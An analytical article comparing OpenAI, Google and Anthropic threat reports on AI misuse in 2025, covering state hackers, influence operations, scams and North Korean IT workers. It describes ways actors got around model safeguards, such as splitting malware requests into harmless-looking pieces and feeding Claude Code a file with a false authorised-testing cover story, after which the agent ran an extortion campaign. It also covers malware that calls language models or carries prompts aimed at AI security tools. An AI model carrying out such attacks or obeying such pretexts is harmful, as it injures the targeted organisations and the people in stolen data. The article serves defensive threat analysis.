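# OpenAI's 2025 threat reports compared with those of Google and Anthropic

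## The 2025 reports and where their evidence comes from

In a threat report, a company publicly describes how people misused its products and what it did in response. Security firms and social networks have published such reports for years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became the first AI lab to do so in February 2024. Google, which makes the Gemini models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published their own reports in 2025. A typical entry covers a set of banned accounts and describes what their owners asked the model for, who they probably were, and whether their scheme seems to have worked.

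Some security terms recur throughout. A threat actor is a person or group that uses, or tries to use, a system for harmful purposes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the earliest of the year's reports, uses "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to mean government-backed hacking, including espionage and destructive attacks on networks. The term also refers to the groups that do the hacking. An influence operation, which Google calls an "information operation", is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway an online audience, for instance through sockpuppets, which are accounts run under invented identities.

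Attribution means judging who is behind an activity and stating how confident that judgment is. It often rests on circumstantial evidence. In February 2025 OpenAI judged that a group of ChatGPT users had likely worked from China, partly because they wrote their prompts in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese business hours. In October it banned Korean-language accounts whose behaviour matched a security firm's description of North Korean hackers, but wrote that it could not make the attribution independently.

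Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and influence operations, updated its January findings in November with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) in February and two reports titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one in June and one in October. Anthropic published three reports: *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) in late April (despite "March" in its title), *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) in August, and *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November.

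| Report | Published in 2025 | Length | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January | 29 January | 30 pages | Findings grouped by country, no numbered cases |
| OpenAI, February | 21 February | 35 pages | 8 |
| Anthropic, "March" | 23 April | Web post | 4 |
| OpenAI, June | 5 June | 46 pages | 10 |
| Anthropic, August | 27 August | 25 pages | 10 |
| OpenAI, October | 7 October | 37 pages | 7 sections, two of them covering several actors each |
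| Google, November | 5 November | Web article | 5 malware families and 7 accounts of state-linked Gemini use |
| Anthropic, November | 13 November | 13 pages | 1 campaign |

The last column does not measure how much misuse each company had. One OpenAI case concerns five accounts and another concerns dozens, while Google put more than ten Iranian groups into a single chapter. Publication can also trail the events by months. Anthropic's August report includes North Korean accounts created in October 2024, and Google's November report describes malware that GTIG found in early June. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign sooner, two months after detecting it in mid-September.

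### What an AI developer can see

An AI developer holds the prompts, so its investigators can read what a threat actor wanted in the actor's own words, sometimes before anything has reached a target. An email provider may notice a phishing message when someone sends it, and a social network may notice a fake post when it goes up, but neither sees the drafting. OpenAI's February report called the AI developer's position a "unique vantage point". It distinguished AI companies from "upstream" services such as email and internet providers and from "downstream" ones such as social media, and observed that threat actors often used OpenAI's models for several kinds of work at once, from debugging code to writing posts.

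OpenAI's access to ChatGPT activity can expose links between activities that look separate from outside. One actor used ChatGPT to write short English comments attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, and accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted them on X. The same actor produced long Spanish articles critical of the United States, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published. OpenAI wrote that it might have attributed the comments to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation, if they had been the only activity. In another case, a single ChatGPT account was used to write material for two Iranian operations that researchers had previously reported as separate. OpenAI described the overlap as a possible relationship between operators.

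Hackers can reveal details of their operations when they ask for help with broken code. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and the encryption key, which GTIG used to disrupt the wider campaign. North Korean users debugging code in ChatGPT revealed web addresses hosting malicious files that security vendors apparently did not know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors' products could then detect the files. Propagandists can also reveal how they work. The users behind one Chinese operation had ChatGPT draft what looked like a staff performance review, with timelines, target platforms and the routine for maintaining fake accounts, and OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched it.

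The developer cannot see what happens after text or code leaves its product. Scammers who translated their chats through ChatGPT mentioned sums in the thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not tell whether victims had paid. It also saw a user debug code for a tool meant to monitor social media for the Chinese security services. The code called on one of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI could not establish whether or where the tool ran.

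The security technologist Bruce Schneier expected this kind of lack of visibility to spread. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), he called the June report a "brief window" because he thought threat actors would be running models on their own machines by the following year. Not all of them have made that move. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases up to August 2026 in which suspected state groups and criminals were still using Claude. However, an actor who had moved entirely to a local model would not appear in a report based on Claude accounts.

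Prompts are also often inconclusive evidence, because many of the requests are ones an ordinary user might make, such as translating a message, fixing a script or building a website. In October, OpenAI called these requests a "gray zone" and wrote that it looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. GTIG had the same difficulty with a Chinese-linked hacker who told Gemini that the questions were for a capture-the-flag contest, a legitimate hacking competition. GTIG noted that the prompts would have been harmless if they had come from a real contestant. Interpreting prompts therefore depends heavily on knowing who sent them, and the three companies had different starting points for identifying users.

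### How each company arrives at a case

For Google's January report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) started with government-backed groups it already tracked. It followed these groups and their infrastructure through technical signals, and matched those signals to activity on Google's own services to find the groups' accounts. Its analysts, with help from a language model, then examined the prompts those accounts had entered in the Gemini web application. GTIG wanted to know how the groups were using AI and whether any of the activity amounted to a new method of attack.

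This method is a sound way to learn what known state hackers do with a chatbot, because the attribution comes from evidence gathered elsewhere, not from the prompts. It works poorly for finding anyone new, since a criminal with no history in GTIG's files would not enter the sample, however inventive the prompts. Likewise, the report's figures on which countries used Gemini most cover only the groups GTIG tracks and could match to accounts.

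By November GTIG was drawing on more kinds of evidence. It still described prompts from state-linked users of Gemini, but it also analysed malware that contacts a language model while running, and it followed advertisements for illicit AI tools on English- and Russian-language underground forums. Some of this evidence came from outside Google's products. One program, which GTIG attributed to the Russian state group APT28, sent its requests to a Chinese open model through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The November report reached more alarming conclusions than the January one, but part of that change may come from the wider range of evidence.

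OpenAI's leads came from its own monitoring, outside tips and luck. Its monitoring caught a Russian-speaking malware developer in the operation it named ScopeCreep, even though the developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation about a single improvement to the code. OpenAI credited its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but didn't explain how that process works. Meta supplied leads on a Cambodian job scam and a Chinese influence operation, and an unnamed industry partner pointed OpenAI to the North Korean accounts. In two investigations, scammers sending bulk text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator's phone.

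Once OpenAI has a suspect account, it searches the internet for the account's output. It matched text from ChatGPT to the published Spanish articles, which often appeared on the day the actor generated them. Before Ghana's 2024 presidential election, an operation had ChatGPT write supportive comments in batches of 30, and investigators sometimes found all 30 under a single Instagram post. Matching is harder when the actor edits the text before publishing it. For one set of Iranian articles, OpenAI used its own models to compare the generated and published versions and concluded that the published one was very likely a rewrite.

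The method suits influence operations because their output is meant to be public. It is much less useful for hacking, where OpenAI relies on security firms. In October, OpenAI linked a group of Chinese-language accounts to hackers whom the firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described. In at least one case, the email address for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

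Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team is responsible for finding what automated screening misses. The "March" report names three tools. Classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers for harmful content. Clio, which is designed to protect users' privacy, looks for patterns across large volumes of conversations. Hierarchical summarization condenses large volumes of conversations so that analysts can search them for misuse.

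The August report connects particular cases to particular routes:

- Ad hoc threat hunting, meaning a search by analysts without a prior alert, turned up the year's main extortion case and a Chinese-linked campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure.
- Clio led to a Russian-speaking malware developer.
- Public reporting, followed by private exchanges with other organisations, led to North Koreans who held remote jobs under false identities.
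- An independent researcher's lead exposed a Telegram bot for romance scammers.
- Automated checks banned accounts belonging to a North Korean malware campaign before anyone had entered a prompt.

That last case involved no use of AI, which is odd for a report on AI misuse. Anthropic could only infer from the actors' earlier campaigns what they "may have intended" to do with Claude. The case is good evidence about the account checks, but it doesn't show what Claude would have added.

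Clio and open-ended hunting can in principle find people nobody was looking for, which Google's January method could not, but they do not produce a representative sample. Anthropic picked its "March" cases because they illustrated emerging trends, and in 2026 it said that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI likewise called its October material on Chinese government-linked users a selection and a "limited snapshot". A reader can learn from such cases that something has happened at least once, but not how often it happens. If Anthropic's cases look more dramatic than OpenAI's in a given year, that is partly because Anthropic went looking for dramatic cases.

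### Chat assistants and coding agents

The companies also monitored different products. Google's January report covers the web version of Gemini, and OpenAI's case studies cover ChatGPT accounts. Both are chat assistants that respond to typed requests with text, images or code. A hacker who wants to use that code has to copy it to another machine and run it there. If it fails, the hacker pastes the error message back into the chat and tries again, as the ScopeCreep developer did.

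A coding agent is an AI tool that runs commands as well as writing code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, works in the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The user sets a goal, and Claude Code runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, without the user having to copy anything between steps. One of the Chinese-linked hackers in OpenAI's June report was researching how to build such a loop by hand. OpenAI said the hacker planned to give a language model the output of a network scanner, have it write commands to run, and feed the results back to get further commands.

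Claude Code is central to several of Anthropic's cases. In the August report, the extortionist ran it against victims' networks, which Anthropic called "vibe hacking", and a Spanish-speaking actor used it to maintain a shop for stolen credit cards. The Russian-speaking malware developer switched between Claude Code, the ordinary chat site and the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. An entry on synthetic identities also mentions Claude Code, but most of its text duplicates the entry on the card shop, so the mention may be an editing error. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news article, identifies Claude Code as the tool used in the November espionage campaign.

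The division between the companies has exceptions. Claude Code does not appear in any of the four cases in Anthropic's "March" report, although in one of them the operator had Claude choose when more than a hundred social media bots should like, share or comment. Google's November report goes well beyond chat. It describes an experimental program that requests code from Gemini's API to disguise itself, and a credential stealer that uses AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer.

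An attacker can do more with a coding agent than with a chat window, and the company behind the agent can also see more of what the attacker does. In October OpenAI wrote that a Russian-speaking malware developer had not used its models to execute any tools, and that it could not verify what the developer did elsewhere. When someone runs an intrusion through a coding agent, the commands and the replies from the victim's network pass through the model, so the company can follow the break-in as well as the preparation. This is probably why Anthropic could estimate how many organisations the extortionist it reported had hit, while OpenAI's entries on malware usually end with code that someone may or may not have used. The added capability and the added visibility both make Anthropic's cases look more serious than OpenAI's, and the published material does not show how much each contributes.

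## Which threat actors each company saw

All three companies reported hackers linked to China and North Korea. Google and OpenAI also described Iranian activity, but Anthropic attributed none of its 2025 cases to Iran. Criminals dominate Anthropic's August report and appear often in OpenAI's reports. They are almost absent from Google's January report on Gemini users because Google set out to study government-backed hackers and influence operations.

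### Government-backed hackers

In January, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but it gave details for only four of those countries.

| Country | Government-backed hacking groups | Influence-operation groups |
|---|---|---|
| China | Over 20 | 3 |
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

China had the most hacking groups using Gemini, but Iranian hackers used it the most, and one group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian hackers' use. Iranian operations also produced three quarters of all influence-operation prompts. A single pro-China group, DRAGONBRIDGE, accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese influence-operation activity.

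Russian hackers used Gemini very little, and most of what they asked looked harmless. GTIG didn't know why they used it so little, but suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian-made tools, running models on their own machines, or favouring another Western model.

Later evidence gives these guesses some support. The APT28 malware in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report shows that at least one Russian group was using AI other than Gemini. The group reached the model through a commercial hosting platform, probably with stolen access tokens, rather than running it on its own machines. In 2026 Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator who had used Claude to automate phishing and malware development, and whose activity matched public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. That fits the idea that some Russian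 hackers preferred another Western model, although the case comes from well after the period Google studied.

The state-linked hackers OpenAI reported came from China and, probably, North Korea. In June OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The users wanted help with scripts to guess passwords and scan servers, and they looked up public information on US Special Operations Command and satellite ground stations. The Russian-speaking malware developers in OpenAI's reports do not seem to have been state-linked. OpenAI linked the one in its October report to criminal groups and did not tie the ScopeCreep malware operation to any government.

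The longest hacking campaign in Anthropic's August report targeted Vietnam. Over nine months, a Chinese-speaking hacker used Claude to write scanners for Vietnamese internet addresses, probe websites for weak upload forms, crack passwords and plan how to move through networks. The work covered 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do during an attack. Anthropic judged that the hacker appeared to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.

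Anthropic considered the hacker's methods, language and choice of targets consistent with a Chinese APT but did not name a group. The hacker could belong to one of the Chinese groups that Google counted, or to one that Google had never tracked.

### Propaganda, fraud and surveillance

OpenAI and Anthropic covered a wider range of actors than Google did. Sorted by main activity, their 2025 cases look like this:

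| Main activity | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, October | Anthropic, "March" | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking and malware | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Scams and other fraud | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraudulent employment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

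Some cases fit more than one row. OpenAI's June report describes a small network, which OpenAI named VAGue Focus, that posed as journalists on X but seemed mainly to be seeking intelligence. The network translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy, and offers to buy classified documents.

OpenAI thought four of its ten June cases, including VAGue Focus, likely originated in China. The other three involved the two Panda groups, a network that generated comments attacking a Taiwanese video game, and a network that argued both sides of the American debate on tariffs. The remaining six cases included activity apparently from Russia, Iran, Cambodia and the Philippines.

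An operation's country of origin does not show that its government was responsible. OpenAI linked the Philippine operation, which praised President Marcos in thousands of short comments, to a marketing company called Comm&Sense. Stop News, a Russian operation, promoted Russia's role in Africa and also made ads for unlicensed gambling, which OpenAI considered consistent with a marketing firm that sells both propaganda and ordinary advertising. One user in the network attacking the Taiwanese game claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of that.

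The scam networks in OpenAI's October report probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims. The Myanmar network also used it for office tasks such as drawing up schedules and assigning desks and dormitory places.

OpenAI's surveillance cases mostly concern plans and sales material. In October, the company described a user, likely connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare travel bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people the authorities considered high-risk. Another user wanted promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't establish whether any government had used the tools. It also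 thought these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own initiative rather than institutions adopting it.

Anthropic's first report of the year was more mixed than its second. Besides an influence-for-hire service, Anthropic described three actors in its "March" report:

- A skilled developer collected leaked passwords for security cameras and built tools to try them out.
- Fraudsters posing as hiring managers targeted job seekers in Eastern Europe. They gave Claude clumsy English and asked for it back as a native speaker would write it.
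- A novice built software for exposing people's private information and for controlling their computers remotely.

Anthropic had not confirmed that any of these three succeeded. By August its cases were mainly criminal. Seven of the ten have no reported link to a state, and they include extortion, ransomware, stolen credit cards and romance scams. The change may reflect what Claude's users were doing, or only which cases Anthropic chose to publish.

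### North Korean IT workers

All three companies saw people who seemed to be part of the same scheme, in which North Koreans take remote technology jobs at Western companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the scheme involves thousands of workers and has affected hundreds of US-based companies.

Google's evidence from Gemini concerns the job hunt. One North Korean-backed group used Gemini to draft cover letters from job postings and asked it about average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG knew these requests came from the group, but acknowledged that any job seeker might ask similar questions.

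OpenAI saw more of the process. In February it described users who generated résumés, invented referees and asked for answers to interview questions. After apparently getting jobs, they used ChatGPT to write code, message colleagues and think up excuses for avoiding video calls.

By June some users had scripts that produced résumés to match particular job descriptions. OpenAI thought there were two kinds of user. Core operators ran the automation and wrote advertisements to recruit helpers, including people in the United States who would receive company laptops and let others control them remotely. The others, probably contractors, filled in applications and wrote to the core operators about their pay. Some of the operators seemed to be in Africa. OpenAI found the behaviour consistent with North Korean schemes but could not determine anyone's location or nationality.

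About 80% of the workers' use of Claude that Anthropic saw was consistent with active employment. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, general programming 26%, interview preparation 10%, and work on servers and databases 3%. Anthropic concluded that the workers seemed unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude.

Google saw the scheme's job applications and Anthropic saw the work itself, perhaps because they caught it at different stages. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since the users in OpenAI's February case both applied for jobs and did the work.

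The companies may also have seen different people. GTIG was studying state hacking groups, so the people who used Gemini to write cover letters may have been helping IT workers rather than applying for jobs themselves. When GTIG looked at the IT workers, it found their accounts on other services, including two writing tools and a company that hires people to train AI models. The contractors OpenAI reported may not have been North Korean. None of the companies has shown whether its users overlapped with those of the other two.

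OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly in how they interpreted similar behaviour. Both saw workers use a model to write their code and their messages to colleagues. OpenAI thought the workers were trying to be more efficient, while Anthropic thought they lacked the skills for their jobs. Anthropic argued that North Korea once had to train such workers for years at elite universities, and that AI had removed this bottleneck.

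Anthropic's data are better evidence that workers used Claude to do their jobs than that they could not have done them without it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, which an experienced Go developer would hardly need to ask. But Anthropic labels its examples as simulated, so a reader can't tell how typical they are. A competent engineer with several jobs might also hand most of the work to Claude, and Anthropic thought that each worker could now probably hold more than one job.

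### The influence service and "A2Z"

The influence-for-hire service in Anthropic's "March" report ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. Its clients were in several countries, all outside the United States. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind them.

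In October OpenAI said it had seen the same actor before. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network of around 150 accounts, also on X and Facebook, that mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. Other accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest, supported the far right in France or posed as American liberals. This range of subjects led OpenAI to suspect a commercial operation. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed reporting had made it possible to link the two cases, but it did not publish the evidence for the link.

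OpenAI had cut off A2Z in early June 2024. The social media accounts then stopped posting through the elections in the European Union, Britain and France. Some returned in late August, and a few of their new posts showed signs of being generated by AI, though not by OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not identify the replacement, so it is unclear whether those posts came from Claude. The ban disrupted the operation for more than two months, but the actor still ran a similar service with another company's model.

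Other actors used several models at once. A Telegram bot for romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users, advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" for emotional messages and used other models for pictures. Stop News used ChatGPT to turn scripts into prompts for a video generator that OpenAI could not identify. Adding the companies' cases together would therefore count some actors, such as A2Z, twice.

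### Why the counts cannot rank countries or companies

Google's figures cover only groups that GTIG already tracked. Google did not say how many it tracked in each country, so the three Russian groups could be a large or small share of Russia's total. It also did not give the total number of prompts, so Iran's three quarters could be of a few hundred prompts or of a million.

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend on which cases they chose to publish. Four of OpenAI's ten June cases likely came from China, but this doesn't mean that 40% of ChatGPT misuse did. An actor's absence from a report also doesn't show that the company had no such users. Anthropic published no case of government surveillance in 2025. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described users linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In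 Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities had used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers on people from mobile phone data. Anthropic disrupted the reported activity between December 2025 and August 2026, so it is unclear whether similar users were already using Claude when it published its 2025 reports.

The reports also cover different periods. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that Google's January research covered 2024 (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*). Comparing it with Anthropic's August report means comparing different model generations as well as different companies.

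Rules on access also affect which actors appear in the reports and how easily investigators can identify them. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that it does not allow access from China either, so the Chinese users in one case connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Investigators then have to rely more on clues such as language, which probably make a Chinese-speaking group easier to locate than one that writes in English.

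Most of the figures needed to put these cases in proportion are missing. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but it did not say how many others it had found. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025 (2025 edition), 1.45 million for the second half (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). These totals cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the rules on supported regions, and Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts belonged to threat actors. The rise could come from more misuse, more users or stricter enforcement.

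OpenAI came closest to an overall figure in its work on scams. It estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than scammers used it to carry them out. These estimates, which cover only the use OpenAI could recognise, imply at least several hundred thousand uses by scammers a month, far more than its handful of published cases might suggest.

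None of the companies published a detection rate, the share of threat actors on its service that it catches. To calculate one, a company would have to know how many it had missed. The number missed could matter. The Vietnam campaign, for example, lasted nine months, and Anthropic found it through ad hoc threat hunting. Anthropic did not say how long the hacker had been using Claude by then.

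## How much AI helped the attackers

Uplift is what an actor could do with AI beyond what the same actor could have done without it. An AI company can see part of the first half of that comparison, but it has to infer the second. The companies also looked for different kinds of help:

- A novel capability is a technique or result not already available from public sources.
- Speed or volume means that the actor does familiar work faster, or does more of it.
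- Missing skill means that AI does something other people know how to do but this actor does not.
- Execution means that the AI carries out the work itself, for example by running commands on a victim's network.

### What each company tested

In its hacking cases, OpenAI checks whether its models gave attackers new capabilities. In June it found no evidence that the models had given users linked to the two Panda groups anything they couldn't have obtained from "multiple publicly available resources". In October it reached the same conclusion about a Russian-speaking malware developer, and it found no evidence of new offensive capabilities in that report's other hacking cases. It did see attackers trying to work faster. For instance, Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry mostly wanted "incremental efficiency" in drafting phishing emails and fixing their tools.

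Few chatbot cases would meet this test, because language models learn largely from public text and most of what a chatbot can explain to a hacker is already public. OpenAI's case studies also give the conclusion without listing the public sources it had in mind. The result depends partly on ChatGPT's safeguards, since it covers only what these actors got out of ChatGPT and not what OpenAI's models could have produced without safeguards. The October developer, for example, could not get malware by asking for it directly, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

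Google also looked for novel capabilities, but it wrote more about speed. In January, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that government-backed groups were getting productivity gains from Gemini but had not developed novel capabilities. It compared the benefit for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two ready-made toolkits for breaking into networks. GTIG thought less skilled actors could also learn and build tools more quickly, though its sample of state-backed groups was poorly suited to testing this. Gemini's safeguards also limited the help attackers got, since attempts to bypass them with jailbreak prompts copied from the internet failed.

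Producing more content does not always make an operation more effective. The Philippine operation generated thousands of comments, but none of those OpenAI found online drew more than single-digit numbers of replies, likes or shares.

In August Anthropic considered what each attacker could have done without AI, and concluded that people with few technical skills had used Claude for work, such as developing ransomware, that would once have taken years of training. It reached a similar conclusion about North Korean IT workers. It also reported that attackers had used Claude to carry out attacks, which OpenAI and Google had not found in their users' chats.

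These findings can all be true. Suppose someone who cannot program gets a chatbot to write ransomware from published encryption methods. OpenAI would find no novel capability, because a competent programmer could have built it from public sources. Google could fairly describe the result as faster development of a familiar tool. Anthropic would point out that this person could not have built it without the chatbot.

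Anthropic and OpenAI use the word "novel" differently. When Anthropic wrote that unskilled criminals could now create "novel malware", it meant newly written programs. Under OpenAI's test, a newly written program is not a novel capability if public sources already explain how to make it.

### Malware developers with and without skills

Four malware cases show how much the choice of test affects the description.

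| Actor | Existing skill, according to the company | The company's view of AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep developer (OpenAI, June) | Knew how Windows works internally | An attempt to speed up development; the malware was not particularly novel |
| Russian-speaking developer (OpenAI, October) | Many requests required deep knowledge of Windows | No evidence of novel capability |
| Russian-speaking developer (Anthropic, August) | Strong knowledge of Windows internals | Relied heavily on Claude to write the code |
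| UK ransomware seller (Anthropic, August) | Seemed unable to build the main features | Seemingly complete dependence on Claude |

The three Russian-speaking developers look much alike. Each understood the system they were attacking and used a model to write or repair code. Anthropic titled its case "No-code malware development campaign", although it credited the developer with understanding assembly, a low-level programming language. "No-code" usually refers to building software without knowing how to program, so the label makes sense only if it means that the developer had Claude write the code. OpenAI's October developer was doing something similar, and OpenAI described that case as "vibe-coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it.

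There is some evidence that the malware developer in Anthropic's report worked fast. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Submissions came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign of possible use against victims. But malware authors also upload their own work to see whether antivirus products detect it, as Google Threat Intelligence Group suspected in a case it reported in February 2026. OpenAI also found samples of the ScopeCreep malware on VirusTotal. It thought the malware was probably in use but saw no sign that it had spread widely.

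The UK ransomware seller is a better example of someone who lacked skill. Anthropic said this person did not seem able to write the encryption, hide the program from security software or fix faults without Claude. The seller had nonetheless advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and Anthropic's analysts judged the ransomware capable. The seller charged $400 for the ransomware alone, $800 for a kit with a control panel for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool that disguised Windows programs from antivirus software.

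If Anthropic was right that the seller couldn't write ransomware without AI, then AI helped a lot, because the seller would otherwise have had no product of their own. But the evidence that the seller lacked this ability is thin. Anthropic published screenshots of the sales posts and an analysis of the malware, but none of the conversations in which the seller got stuck. It also didn't say how many people bought the ransomware or identify any victims. Criminals could already buy ransomware before chatbots could write it, so AI may have helped the seller much more than it helped the customers.

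### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's main evidence in August that AI could carry out an attack as well as help to prepare one was a case it called "vibe hacking". A single criminal used Claude Code in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting the victims' files and charging for the key, as most ransomware attackers do.

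The criminal used Claude Code at every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, and during break-ins it searched networks and collected passwords. When security software caught the criminal's tools, it suggested new ways to disguise them. It then copied and sorted the stolen records, which included medical files, bank details and Social Security numbers.

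Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes it wrote quoted exact financial figures and employee numbers, and gave victims 48 to 72 hours to respond. For each victim it drew up a plan with several ways to make money, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling its data or extorting the people named in the data. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but wrote elsewhere in the same report that some exceeded $500,000.

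The extortionist supplied much of the method. Claude Code can read instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, where programmers normally describe a project and how they like to work. The extortionist's file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, detailed attack methods and a way to prioritise targets. Anthropic's simulated version of the file also includes a seven-step checklist for each new network.

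Within the operator's instructions, Claude decided how to get into particular networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. Anthropic called the instruction file "simply a preferential guide" and concluded that Claude had made both strategic and tactical decisions. That conclusion is partly right, since choosing a ransom is more than a technical detail, but the operator had already chosen the crime, the general methods and how to rank victims. Anthropic did not say how often the operator rejected Claude's suggestions.

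Anthropic also concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of "an entire cybercriminal team". It offered no comparison with a real team, such as how many organisations a group of a given size usually breaches each month. "Potentially affecting" is also a loose standard, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 17 organisations lost data or received a demand. It also did not report that anyone paid, and an extortion team needs to collect money as well as break into networks.

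The operator's level of skill is also unclear. Someone who can write down detailed attack methods probably knows something about hacking, so this may have been an experienced criminal saving time rather than a beginner. The case does support the claim that one person attacked many organisations within a month while Claude did much of the hands-on work. That is substantial uplift in volume and execution, even if no victim paid. In Anthropic's November espionage case, Claude did even more of the execution, this time for a group that Anthropic judged to be state-sponsored.

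### Malware that calls a language model

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group changed its assessment, announcing that adversaries were no longer using AI only for productivity but were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It did so because it had found programs that send a prompt to a language model while running and use the reply. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, whereas some of the code in these programs does not exist until the attack is under way.

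Its own list was more mixed:

| Program | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the program's code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts for ransomware | Experimental, a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands to collect files and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's computer search for passwords and other secrets | Used in operations |
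| FRUITSHELL | The program carries prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools | Used in operations |

PROMPTFLUX was the most ambitious design. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour, so that antivirus software could not rely on recognising a fixed file. But in the samples GTIG examined, the developer had switched off the function that replaced the old code, and the program could not break into a victim's computer or network. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Malware that depends on a company's model can stop working when the company cuts off its access.

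PROMPTSTEAL is better evidence of a real change, because Russia's APT28 used it against Ukraine. GTIG called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations. But the commands it requested were for simple tasks, such as copying documents into a folder, and any competent malware developer could have written them in advance. Getting commands from a model may make the malware harder to detect, but GTIG did not show that it stole more than conventional malware would have.

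GTIG also kept its earlier view of ordinary Gemini users, repeatedly describing their activity in the same report as "productivity vs. novel capabilities". In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Sandra Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, described the new malware more cautiously than the report's opening did, writing that threat actors were "experimenting with deploying" it.

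Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) classed some cases as productivity gains that Anthropic might have classed as AI making up for missing skill. In two such cases, attackers used Gemini for work that was new to them, although others had done it before. A suspected Chinese hacker used it to work on cloud systems that GTIG said the hacker did not know well. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros had moved from public tools to writing its own malware, with research help from Gemini, and GTIG called this "an evolution in the group's capability".

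### How the 2026 reports moved the assessments

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This does not contradict what it wrote in November, because a technique can be new without changing the threat landscape. GTIG had also found another program, HONESTCUE, that requested code from Gemini while running, but its developer still seemed to be testing the idea. GTIG had better evidence that chatbot research led to attacks. One actor had used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of the accounts.

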